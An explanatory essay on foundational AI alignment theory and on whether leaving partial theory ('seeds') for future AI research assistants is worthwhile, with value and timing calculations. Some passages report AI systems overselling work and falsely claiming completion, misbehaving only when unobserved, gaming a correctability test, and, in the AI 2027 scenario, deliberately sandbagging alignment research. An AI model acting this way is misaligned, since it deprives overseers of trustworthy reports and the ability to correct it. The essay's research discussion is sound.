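# Foundational alignment research as groundwork for AI research assistants

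## What are foundational alignment research and AI research assistants?

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Foundational alignment research is the theoretical part of the field. It examines what agents, goals, learning and oversight are, and aims to explain how an AI system can come to do what people intend. An AI research assistant is an AI system that does parts of research while a person sets the question and judges the result. The two are connected because much of the theoretical work is slow and unfinished, while AI systems are quickly getting better at research. Researchers disagree about whether people should keep working on the theory in the meantime.

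Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* defines an aligned system as one that genuinely tries to do what it is supposed to do, such as following its developer's written specification or a reasonable reading of its instructions. According to the post, current systems fall short in mundane ways, mostly on large or difficult tasks. They oversell their work, leave out problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

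People can often catch failures like these by inspecting the work. That gets harder with a system capable of serious harm, because nobody can safely give it the opportunity to cause it and watch what it does. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that experimenters have to rely on stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately made misaligned, and readings of a network's internal activity. Someone must then judge what those results imply about the system itself.

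Theory is supposed to help with that last step. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the researcher Jeremy Gillen compares AI with other kinds of engineering. In most of them, engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen yet and base designs on that reasoning. AI has no equivalent so far. Even the goal is vague, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists as an open problem the lack of a mathematically precise, usable definition of alignment for systems that act over many steps.

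### The main lines of theory

Agent foundations is the search for mathematical and philosophical accounts of agency, decision and self-reference. Textbook models put the agent outside its environment. It receives observations and sends out actions, but nothing in the environment can alter it directly. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may meet copies of itself there. Researchers call such an agent embedded. Gillen's team wants to build on past results, including logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or refuted. Self-modification is one of the open problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out conditions that a good Bayesian theory of embedded agents should satisfy, but explicitly leaves aside the case where the agent or its environment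 rewrites the agent's policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions).

Learning theory studies what a system will end up doing, given its data and the way it learns. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, but a learner that is a small part of its world cannot hold a complete hypothesis about that world. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from this weakness. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions and scores each policy by its worst expected result over the set. The border between this work and agent foundations is loose, and LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, lists Kosoy's agenda in its *Agent Foundations* index.

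Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can compute the same function. Its central formula is roughly

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the lowest average error in some region of parameter settings, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solutions in that region are. An idealised Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest F. λ is half the number of parameters in an ordinary statistical model, but it can be far lower in a neural network. With little data the second term counts for more, so the learner may settle on a simple solution that fits badly, then jump to a complex one as n grows. Engineers train networks by adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce error, not by Bayesian updating, and how far the theory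 applies to that process is an open question.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. One concrete task is to estimate a network's average output, given its weights and a distribution of inputs. The obvious method is to average the network's outputs on N random inputs, which gives an error proportional to 1/√N. This is close to useless for a behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs, which might be how often a system misbehaves if it does so only when nobody can catch it. ARC's "mechanistic" methods try to derive the answer from the weights, and have to be competitive with sampling. ARC reports fairly general methods for one family of such problems, and has set up a public contest to improve its algorithms for simple networks with random weights. It is not yet clear that the approach will extend to trained networks,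 which are harder because training has put structure into the weights.

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge alone. In debate, the best-known proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. Theorists try to establish when such a procedure favors true claims. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and the main methods related to it share an unsolved problem: how to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten experiments each have a one in ten chance of misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. A judge who has checked each experiment separately may still not know which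 case applies.

### From assistant to automated researcher

At the far end from the research assistant is the automated researcher, an AI system that carries a project from idea to result with little human input. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale for the ground between them. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, broke the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each for how far current AI automates it:

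| Rating | What AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists: real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: large chunks of the task under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

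Epoch describes its ratings as quite subjective. They apply to individual tasks, so one model can lead on writing experiment code and add almost nothing to choosing what to study. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since rated its own research and development this way. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story, reports that as of August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from about 1% earlier in the year. It collaborated on more than 90% and did none fully autonomously. Those figures cover AI development as a whole, and I expect theory to be a small part of it.

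The plan to hand alignment itself to such systems predates them. Jan Leike, then co-leader of a team at OpenAI, explained it on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leike wanted to offload as many of the team's own daily tasks as possible.

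### Which parts of the work are hard to automate

Some of those tasks are much easier to offload than others. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field into three. Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of the field's aim. Conceptual alignment research uses theory and judgement to improve that notion, and to work out how to reach the aim and measure progress towards it. Direct alignment work is engineering to make a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

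Cotton-Barratt expects empirical work to become automated more or less by itself, because it needs nearly the same skills as research that makes AI more capable. Conceptual work, which includes foundational research, is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks success would matter most here, and that anyone who could automate conceptual research well would be nearly done, since the resulting systems could prepare the automation of everything else.

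The point about verifiable signals seems too broad for theory that has reached exact conjectures, since a proof is about as verifiable as research gets. Bowkis and colleagues take a more useful distinction from Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is one where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Foundational research mixes the two, often within one project. For example, once someone has defined "disable", proving that a certain kind of agent never disables its off switch is a crisp task, but deciding whether the definition covers what people were worried about is a fuzzy one.

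Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without supporting evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because mistakenly judging a misaligned system safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error.

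For the crisp part of the work, researchers can use a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author states the definitions and the theorem in that language, then supplies the proof. A small core program checks that each step follows by fixed rules, and the software rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or machine, which helps explain why many of AI's 2026 results in mathematics came with formal proofs.

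Lean does not check whether the definitions are right. If someone accidentally defines a "correctable" agent so strictly that no agent qualifies, the theorem "every correctable agent accepts being switched off" is true because there are no correctable agents to violate it, and Lean will accept the proof. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what its author needed it to mean. Formalisation, which turns an informal idea into exact definitions and claims that someone can prove or refute, can introduce this gap at every definition.

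### How short timelines turned people away from theory

Until a few years ago, the main doubt about foundational research was that it would take too long. Theory has to pass from definitions to theorems to something an engineer can use, and each stage may take years. If the whole process takes twenty years and superintelligence arrives in ten, the theory comes too late to help. So as researchers shortened their timelines (their forecasts of when very capable AI would arrive), slow theory looked like a worse use of effort.

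The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is the clearest case. According to its mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the nonprofit made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this second push had "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations, whose team stayed the same size, though MIRI did not try to expand it. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas. The median forecast was nine years away, and one outlier said 52. That year MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

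MIRI's agent foundations team left in mid-2024. MIRI explained in a newsletter that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That August, team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research in general, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

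A reader who commented on the strategy update disputed the inference, guessing that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which is weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Physicists searched for the aether for decades before special relativity suddenly arrived, and the reader took this as a reason for hope. The example does show that progress in theory is hard to predict, but it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough within nine years.

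Another reader responded to the news about the team by arguing that agent foundations should be ready for a possible window of AI-assisted research, which the timelines argument leaves out. This reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, and dropped it only after concluding that the team would do better with a home of its own. Several of the team's members, including Demski, have since regrouped at Resolution, which works on automating alignment research. Gillen, who is on the new team, thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and also plans to try speeding it up with AI.

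The forecasts that made theory look too slow for people to finish are also forecasts of AI systems that may be able to do theory. That prospect could raise or lower the value of starting now. If such systems can complete a half-built theory, the people who began it did not need to finish in time, but if the systems can quickly build a better one from scratch, the early work may have been wasted.

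## Why would unfinished theory be worth more if AI can finish it?

One answer is that unfinished theory can serve as instructions. Seeding means leaving problem statements, definitions, partial results and checkable subgoals for AI systems to continue later. The main case for it comes from a LessWrong post only three paragraphs long. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued roughly as follows:

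1. AI systems will become able to continue alignment research, as assistants or on their own.
2. People can direct these systems better along lines of research that people already understand.
3. Where no such line exists, people have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgment.
4. So partial progress has value now, even on problems that people alone would need decades to solve.

The first premise was still a guess in April 2025, but it has since come true, at least for mathematics. The third premise ties the argument to alignment. A physicist who lets an AI system choose its own research questions mostly risks wasting effort, but an alignment researcher who does the same relies on the system's judgment about how to make AI trustworthy before anyone knows whether the system itself is trustworthy. Vladimir_Nesov accordingly describes today's human research as data for aligning the early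 AI systems that will do alignment research. On this view, a half-finished agenda works like a long, carefully considered prompt. One commenter, Kabir Kumar, thought this point belonged in the post's title.

Nesov's argument doesn't depend on long timelines, the usual reason for working on theory. Progress made in the last few months before AI research takes off would still help, because it would improve the instructions. The argument does need a period when AI systems are good enough to continue the theory and people can still choose what the systems work on and use the answers. Some commenters doubted there will be such a period. Haiku objected that the AI assistant would be misaligned, and Kajus thought the whole idea depended on whether people could trust the assistant.

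Nesov singles out agent foundations and decision theory as the work that gains most from AI that could finish it. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and AI control, which tries to stop a misaligned system from doing damage, could plausibly be useful soon anyway, so they have less need of AI to finish them.

David Manheim, who had defended foundational work before, strongly agreed with the post, but for different reasons. Manheim argued that superintelligence could still be a long way off even if an early form of artificial general intelligence arrives soon, and that aligning the early systems would not necessarily solve the problem for the later ones. Manheim also thinks people undervalue theory because they treat the outcome they consider most likely as certain. The argument is partly the old long-timelines defence, applied to the period after early general intelligence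 arrives. It adds to Nesov's case, since unfinished theory would be useful in the gap between the first capable research systems and superintelligence.

Another commenter warned that approaches that work for people may not work for AI. For example, research on hiding information from AI systems is awkward to delegate to one. Manheim accepted that such work faces a higher bar, but thought people could still investigate it with AI.

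### What a seed might supply

The post mostly discusses direction, meaning guidance about which question to pursue and how. A seed might also save time, give people a standard for judging the results, or draw attention to a question everyone would otherwise miss. A seed can have some of these benefits without the others, and some disappear as AI improves.

Saving time looks like the least durable reason. Mathematicians have proved which arrangements of spheres are densest in 8 and 24 dimensions, and both proofs now have formal, computer-checkable versions. According to Ju and fifteen co-authors (2026), the formal version for dimension 8 started from a blueprint, a detailed plan that people had written for the translation, while the one for dimension 24 came straight from the published paper. The work on dimension 8 may have helped with dimension 24, since the two proofs are closely related.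 Even so, a second blueprint would probably have saved the machines little time.

Starting early matters more when part of the research is waiting. The commenter avturchin compared alignment theory with research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades and no AI system can go back and collect the missing years of data. The comparison seems to me to weaken the case for theory, which has no such data to collect. A definition that takes a person five years to find might take a later AI system an afternoon. Nikola Jurkovic similarly suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy.

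A standard for judging results should last longer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what an AI's internal concepts would have to be like for people to translate them faithfully into human ones. Their approach uses "natural latents". A latent is a hidden variable behind things people can observe, as the temperature of a room lies behind both a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Roughly, it is natural if it meets two conditions:

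- Once you know the latent, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- Once you know either observation, the other tells you nothing more about the latent.

Under these conditions, you may not be able to work out a latent's exact value from what you observe. For example, you can't infer a room's exact temperature from fog on the mirror, but if fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature, you can use either one to tell whether the room is below that temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured more generally that wherever an approximate natural latent exists, there is another, about as good, whose value each observation almost completely determines.

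In April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof of a conjecture about natural latents. Four months later they published their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. One step turned out to be invalid, and they couldn't repair it. A new proof followed in August 2026, written with language models and checked in Lean. Because the conjecture was exact, people could reject a plausible human proof and accept one written with language models without trusting either author. The proof doesn't establish whether natural latents are the right way to compare concepts.

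Resolution is betting on this use of theory. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They argue that theory helps people judge better which automated research is promising, and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also say that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave something for experiments to test. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, but it has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for the attempt.

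The questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, are a natural test of whether writing a question down draws attention to it. He left behind thousands, and a website now collects many of them. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700, and it solved four open ones without human help. Probably nobody would have organised that search if the questions hadn't been written down. The list also drew effort to questions that didn't deserve it. After AI produced a proof for problem 397, people noticed that the problem had already appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

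Attention explains less about the most famous success. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Erdős posed it in 1946, and mathematicians had not forgotten it. His contribution to this result was a good question with an exact statement.

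Direction is harder to test, because most experiments give the AI system its goal in advance. Those experiments offer little support for the value of human guidance. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, with guidance from an expert, failed to find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry called the Hartshorne conjecture. The same model found one in 20 hours without guidance when it ran inside Pharos, a system that organises AI agents like a research group. The organisation of the agents also changed, so the comparison doesn't show that the expert's guidance was useless. Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that reduce common alignment failures, and the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

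In both cases the agents could tell how they were doing, because they had a proof to check or a score to raise. Suppose instead that someone asks an AI system to make sure future systems stay correctable. With no theory to build on, it might well train a model to do better on an existing test of correctability, because it can measure that. A seed that explains why the test misses the problem, and proposes a definition to improve on, would direct it to work on the definition instead. Nesov's argument needs seeds to give this kind of direction, which neither experiment tests.

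### The "second chance" forecast

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from around the turn of 2025, had already reached a similar conclusion from the uneven way AI abilities develop. It predicted that AI would improve especially fast at formally verified mathematics. A proof assistant either accepts or rejects a proof, which gives a clear signal for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for success. By then, DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI had just announced o3, which scored much higher than earlier models on a hard mathematics benchmark.

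The writer, an undergraduate, expected that within months models would write near-superhuman Lean proofs. For a while, they would be brilliant at solving problems but still fairly poor at planning long projects. Theorists could consult them on demand, like "superstar PhD students", and the bottleneck would move from solving problems to posing them. The writer thought the field had two to three months to prepare, mainly by formalising its definitions and compiling banks of questions.

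When those months ran out, AI was still far below that level. In March 2025, in *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each, and had former olympiad contestants and finalists grade the proofs. The best model scored about 25%, and most scored below 5%. The proofs were in ordinary language, so this was not quite the test the post described. But the results supported the post's demand for formal verification, because the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem despite these low scores.

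Progress after that was fast:

| Date | What AI did |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | An OpenAI model solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in ordinary language |
| January 2026 | AI solved Erdős problem 728, with a Lean proof |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems each solved about half of ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research |
| August 2026 | An OpenAI model solved ten open problems, with Lean proofs of all ten |
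| November 2026 | L. Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released as a Lean formalisation |

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which no earlier solution could be found. Liu considers it minor and within reach of known methods. August 2026 is a better date for the arrival of the provers that the post described, which makes the forecast too early by well over a year. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. One reply to the post had said that the period could easily last several years. That was too slow a forecast for provers, but it would have been better advice for anyone planning a research project.

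The post also expected formal proof to come first, but for problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument that another system, Aristotle, used to produce the Lean proof. OpenAI's model also found its ten arguments before formalising them. The expected period of strong provers and weak planners is hard to find in the record, since Resolution dates the rapid improvement of coding agents to late 2025, before most of the important results in mathematics.

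The claim about posing questions has held up better. The February lemmas came from First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians assembled from their own unpublished work. They stressed that most modern research consists of working out what the question is (Anthropic, 2026). Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI does not yet match the best human researchers in this kind of judgment.

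Mathematicians can put off the problem for a while because they have a large stock of questions. By October 2026, OpenAI had run an internal model on about 4,000 of them. Alignment theory has no comparable stock, and many of its questions aren't yet precise enough to attempt.

If posing questions is the bottleneck, it is because good questions are scarce. AI can already produce many questions. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion of what mathematicians should do now, reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety during work on a survey paper. Other commenters, including a working mathematician, thought that many problems in agent foundations were ill-defined or too hard. One example was how an agent should reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Someone has to decide what a good answer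 to such a problem would look like before there is anything to prove, and generating more problems doesn't settle that.

### Putting a value on a seed

A seed is valuable only so far as it changes what happens. Its value is

V × [P(solved in time and used, with the seed) − P(the same, without it)]

where V is the value of having the problem solved in time and used, and P stands for probability. A problem can be enormously important, and AI can be very likely to solve it, while the seed is worth nothing because the two probabilities are equal.

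Take an example in which all the numbers are invented. Let V be 10,000 units, and suppose that four things have to go right, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones did:

| What has to happen | With the seed | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable AI arrives while there is time to use its results | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone has it work on this question | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| It solves the problem | 0.4 | 0.3 |
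| People can trust the answer and use it | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.06 | 0.018 |

The seed is worth 10,000 × (0.06 − 0.018), or 420 units. It draws attention to the question and gives direction, which makes it more likely that someone has AI work on the question. It also saves time, which makes a solution more likely, and provides a standard for judging results, which makes it more likely that people can use the solution.

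The seed is worth less if it loses any one of these advantages, meaning that the figure without it rises to match the figure with it. Its value falls from 420 to 360 if AI is just as likely to solve the problem unaided, to 375 if people are just as likely to trust and use the answer, and to 240 if someone would have AI work on the question anyway. The last change lowers the value most, partly because the example assumes the widest gap there between the figures with and without the seed. A critic who thinks AI systems will find the important questions by themselves would assume a narrower gap.

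A seed can become more valuable as AI improves. Suppose the chance of a solution rises to 0.9 with or without the seed, so the seed no longer saves any useful time. Its value still rises from 420 to 810, because getting AI to work on the right question matters more when AI can usually solve it. If AI would work on the question anyway, the value drops to 270, and if people would also trust the answer just as readily without the seed, it drops to zero. So evidence that AI is getting better at proofs doesn't settle whether seeding is worthwhile. Evidence about how well AI chooses questions when nobody has prepared them would help much more.

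The original seed's value is proportional to the chance that capable AI arrives while there is time to use its results. If that chance were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the seed would be worth 42 units. If Manheim is right that there could be a long gap before superintelligence, the chance might be 0.8, and the seed would be worth 672 units.

Seeds can also do harm. Charbel-Raphaël, who commented on Nesov's post, worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. In the original example, suppose the seed still doubles the chance that someone has AI work on the question, but misleads the AI and cuts its chance of solving it from 0.3 to 0.1. The seed is then worth −30 units. Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. The formula also leaves out the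 effort of writing the paper and whatever else its author could have done with the time.

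## When is it better to wait for AI to do the work?

Theorists could spend the time they put into a seed on other work, and AI may soon be able to create the seed itself with very little effort. According to the redundancy argument, capable AI will redo or bypass early human groundwork so easily that the groundwork adds little. Someone who holds the strongest version of this argument can accept most of the case for seeding: the problems matter, AI will be able to work on them, and people will have time to use the answers. They deny only that an early start makes much difference, because an AI system that can finish a theory can probably begin one too.

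### The wait calculation

The argument borrows from a puzzle about space travel. A crew that leaves for another star today may be overtaken by a faster ship that leaves later. If every crew expects this, none has a reason to leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap and showed that there is a best time to leave. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), Kennedy considers a six-light-year journey, roughly the distance to Barnard's Star, with growth of 1.4% a year. The best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Crews that leave after that arrive later, because the extra wait is longer than the travel time their faster ships save.

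Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, did a half-joking version for computing. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine, and you wait s months before buying a new one, you finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

If a job would take N months on today's computers and computing speed doubles every 18 months, waiting one month to start shortens the computation by about N × (ln 2)/18 months. That saving exceeds the month spent waiting only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, so shorter jobs should start at once.

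In *You should delay engineering-heavy research* (2025), Daniel Paleka applied the idea to AI safety. Paleka suggested assuming that AI halves a project's coding time every year, so a project delayed by two years takes a quarter of the engineering time. At that rate, the threshold in the formula falls from 26 months to about 17. A project with 36 months of coding would finish soonest if it began about a year from now, but one with six months of coding should start today.

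That applies if the aim is to finish early, but Paleka cares at least as much about effort. After a two-year wait, the six-month project takes six weeks, which leaves the researcher four and a half months for something else. So waiting can make sense even when it delays the result, and Paleka advises against starting any bigger project without a clear reason to do it now.

Paleka also reviewed five of his own papers from 2024 and concluded that half were mistimed, though he clearly faults only two. One described a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. The models were soon out of date, and he thought the same study would be cheaper and more relevant in 2026. The other, a 56-page paper, tested whether AI forecasters give consistent answers. He thought a quick 15-page version might have been more efficient, since good AI forecasters didn't exist yet. He was content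 with the timing of the rest, which included a method for stealing part of a commercial model. There is little reason to delay disclosing a security flaw, although he thought newer AI could have cut his work on that paper, mostly ten pages of mathematics, to a few days.

His reasons for doing some work at once are more useful for judging theory than the audit:

- It finds security problems before someone exploits them.
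- It unblocks other research that people were going to do anyway.
- It builds skills that will stay useful.
- It shows something about current AI that affects technical or policy debates.
- It introduces a research agenda and gets other people to think about it.

A good seed could qualify under the second, third or fifth. But Paleka warns that new agendas take time to spread, so with short timelines they are worth introducing only if the author has the credibility, or a plan, to reach the right people. By that standard, a definition isn't worth introducing if nobody will read it until AI is ready to replace it.

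### A human project that AI overtook

The clearest example so far of AI making earlier human work redundant comes from mathematics. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and others began formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which they expected to take years. The plan for the first phase alone was 86 pages long, according to 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a complete proof in 11 days. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Claude did this with limited human guidance. Someone who wanted only the finished formal proof would have lost nothing by waiting until August 2026 to start.

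Buzzard's detailed plan for formalising Fermat's Last Theorem probably saved Claude very little work, because Claude formalised a different proof rather than completing his project. Buzzard explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had been formalising a modern proof, while Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument.

Claude still relied on a proof that mathematicians had found and written up decades before. The 华尔街见闻 report adds that Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. The case is strong evidence that people should leave carrying out a settled plan to AI, but much weaker evidence about problems for which nobody has a plan or an agreed statement.

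Charbel-Raphaël's main objection to Vladimir_Nesov's case for seeding was that, if very capable AI is months or a few years away, deep theory takes time away from the safety of existing systems, or from governance and coordination. Some of that other work could also wait, though. Empirical safety research often involves a lot of engineering, so it will take less effort later, as Paleka describes, unless its results are needed soon. The objection is stronger for governance, because laws and agreements have to be in place before the systems arrive. It also depends on the person, since someone who has spent ten years on decision theory may not be much use in governance work.

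### Five years of work in five weeks

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, illustrates how quickly AI could repeat human work. In the scenario, a leading company in September 2027 runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, so that "a year passes every week" inside this workforce. The forecasters have since pushed their dates back, but the speed matters more here than the dates.

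Suppose theorists spend five years on groundwork, and AI can then do the same research 50 times faster. AI could redo all of it in about five weeks (260 weeks / 50), so if the groundwork only saves time, it saves about five weeks.

Five weeks could still decide the outcome if time is very short. The scenario has about four months between AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers and superintelligence. At 50 times human speed, AI gets through about 17 years of human research in that time. Whether the seed makes a difference then depends on how much work the whole problem needs, including the groundwork:

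| Total work, in years of human research | Without the seed | With the seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 17 | Solved in time | Solved in time |
| 17 to 22 | Too late | Solved in time |
| Over 22 | Too late | Too late |

If you think any total from 0 to 100 years is equally likely, there is a 5% chance that the problem falls in the middle row. That isn't negligible when solving the problem might prevent a catastrophe. With a two-year window, AI would do 100 years of research and solve every problem in that range without the seed, so the five weeks would be worth nothing.

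Thinking 50 times as fast may not speed up research 50-fold. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company whose staff are all world-class, work 50 times as fast and are 50 times as numerous, but have no more computing power than before. Greenblatt's best guess is that it would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as a normal company. At that rate, AI would need three months to redo the five years of groundwork. Theory depends less on large experiments than research on algorithms does, so its speedup may be closer to 50-fold.

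The calculation also treats the AI's five weeks as equal to the theorists' five years, which is right only if the AI does the work honestly. In *AI 2027*, the fast AI researchers are misaligned and deliberately underperform on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose them. Seeding would not prevent this, because such an AI would also sabotage the continuation of a human theory. But people who had developed some of the theory themselves would at least have something independent to compare the AI's work with.

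### Steps that AI cannot speed up

Some research steps take the same time however fast the researcher thinks. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers that split up a job. In a passage that *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) quotes, Amdahl argued that overhead which has to run in sequence puts an upper limit on the whole machine's output. If a fraction f of the work is fixed and AI does the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is

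1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If a tenth of the work can't be sped up and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. The five years of groundwork then take AI about seven months. Six of those months are the fixed part, which even infinitely fast AI could not shorten. AI could therefore no longer redo the groundwork within the four-month window, and a seed would be the only way to have it.

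The result depends heavily on the fixed share. If fixed steps make up a hundredth of the work instead of a tenth, the speed-up is about 34-fold and AI needs only eight weeks. Pure mathematics might have almost no fixed steps, while theory that someone has to test on a model during a long training run might have many. I know of no good measurement of the fixed share for alignment theory.

A seed also saves time on fixed steps only if people can finish them beforehand. Researchers can learn a framework and argue about its definitions now, which may take years, but they can't check a proof that AI hasn't written yet. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what an earlier model does in one. A seed wouldn't remove that delay, although people who already know the theory would presumably check faster.

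Charbel-Raphaël didn't explain where the tenfold discount for short timelines came from. The fixed-step example happens to give a similar figure, since an 8.5-fold speed-up makes the time saved 8.5 times smaller. But the value of groundwork isn't proportional to the time it saves. As the table shows, saving a few weeks can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how near the problem is to the deadline. I think tenfold is a reasonable discount for groundwork that mainly saves labour, but too large for groundwork that changes which question AI works on.

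### Serial and parallel research

Many people can divide up parallel research and do it at the same time. In serial research, each step depends on the one before, so extra people don't help much. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* illustrates the difference with a toy model in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, all at once if there are enough people. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, losing two of those years is fatal, even in exchange for all 900 person-years of parallel work.

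Soares considers theory, and the search for the right concepts, the most serial kind of alignment research. In the worst case, a field may need a new generation that grows up with a half-finished framework, understands it well enough to see what is wrong with it, and is young enough to replace it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of Soares's examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

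AI could speed up serial and parallel work by very different amounts. If it thinks 50 times as fast as people, a 25-year serial piece would take six months, which is too long for the four-month window, even with 300,000 copies. If people had already done the first nine years of it, AI could finish the other 16 in just under four months. If AI instead thinks only twice as fast as people but runs in a million copies, it would finish the parallel work in two and a half years and the serial work in twelve and a half. The redundancy argument is much weaker in that second case. In a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Mis-Understandings made the related point that seeding relies on useful direction from early work, especially if parallelism grows faster than serial speed.

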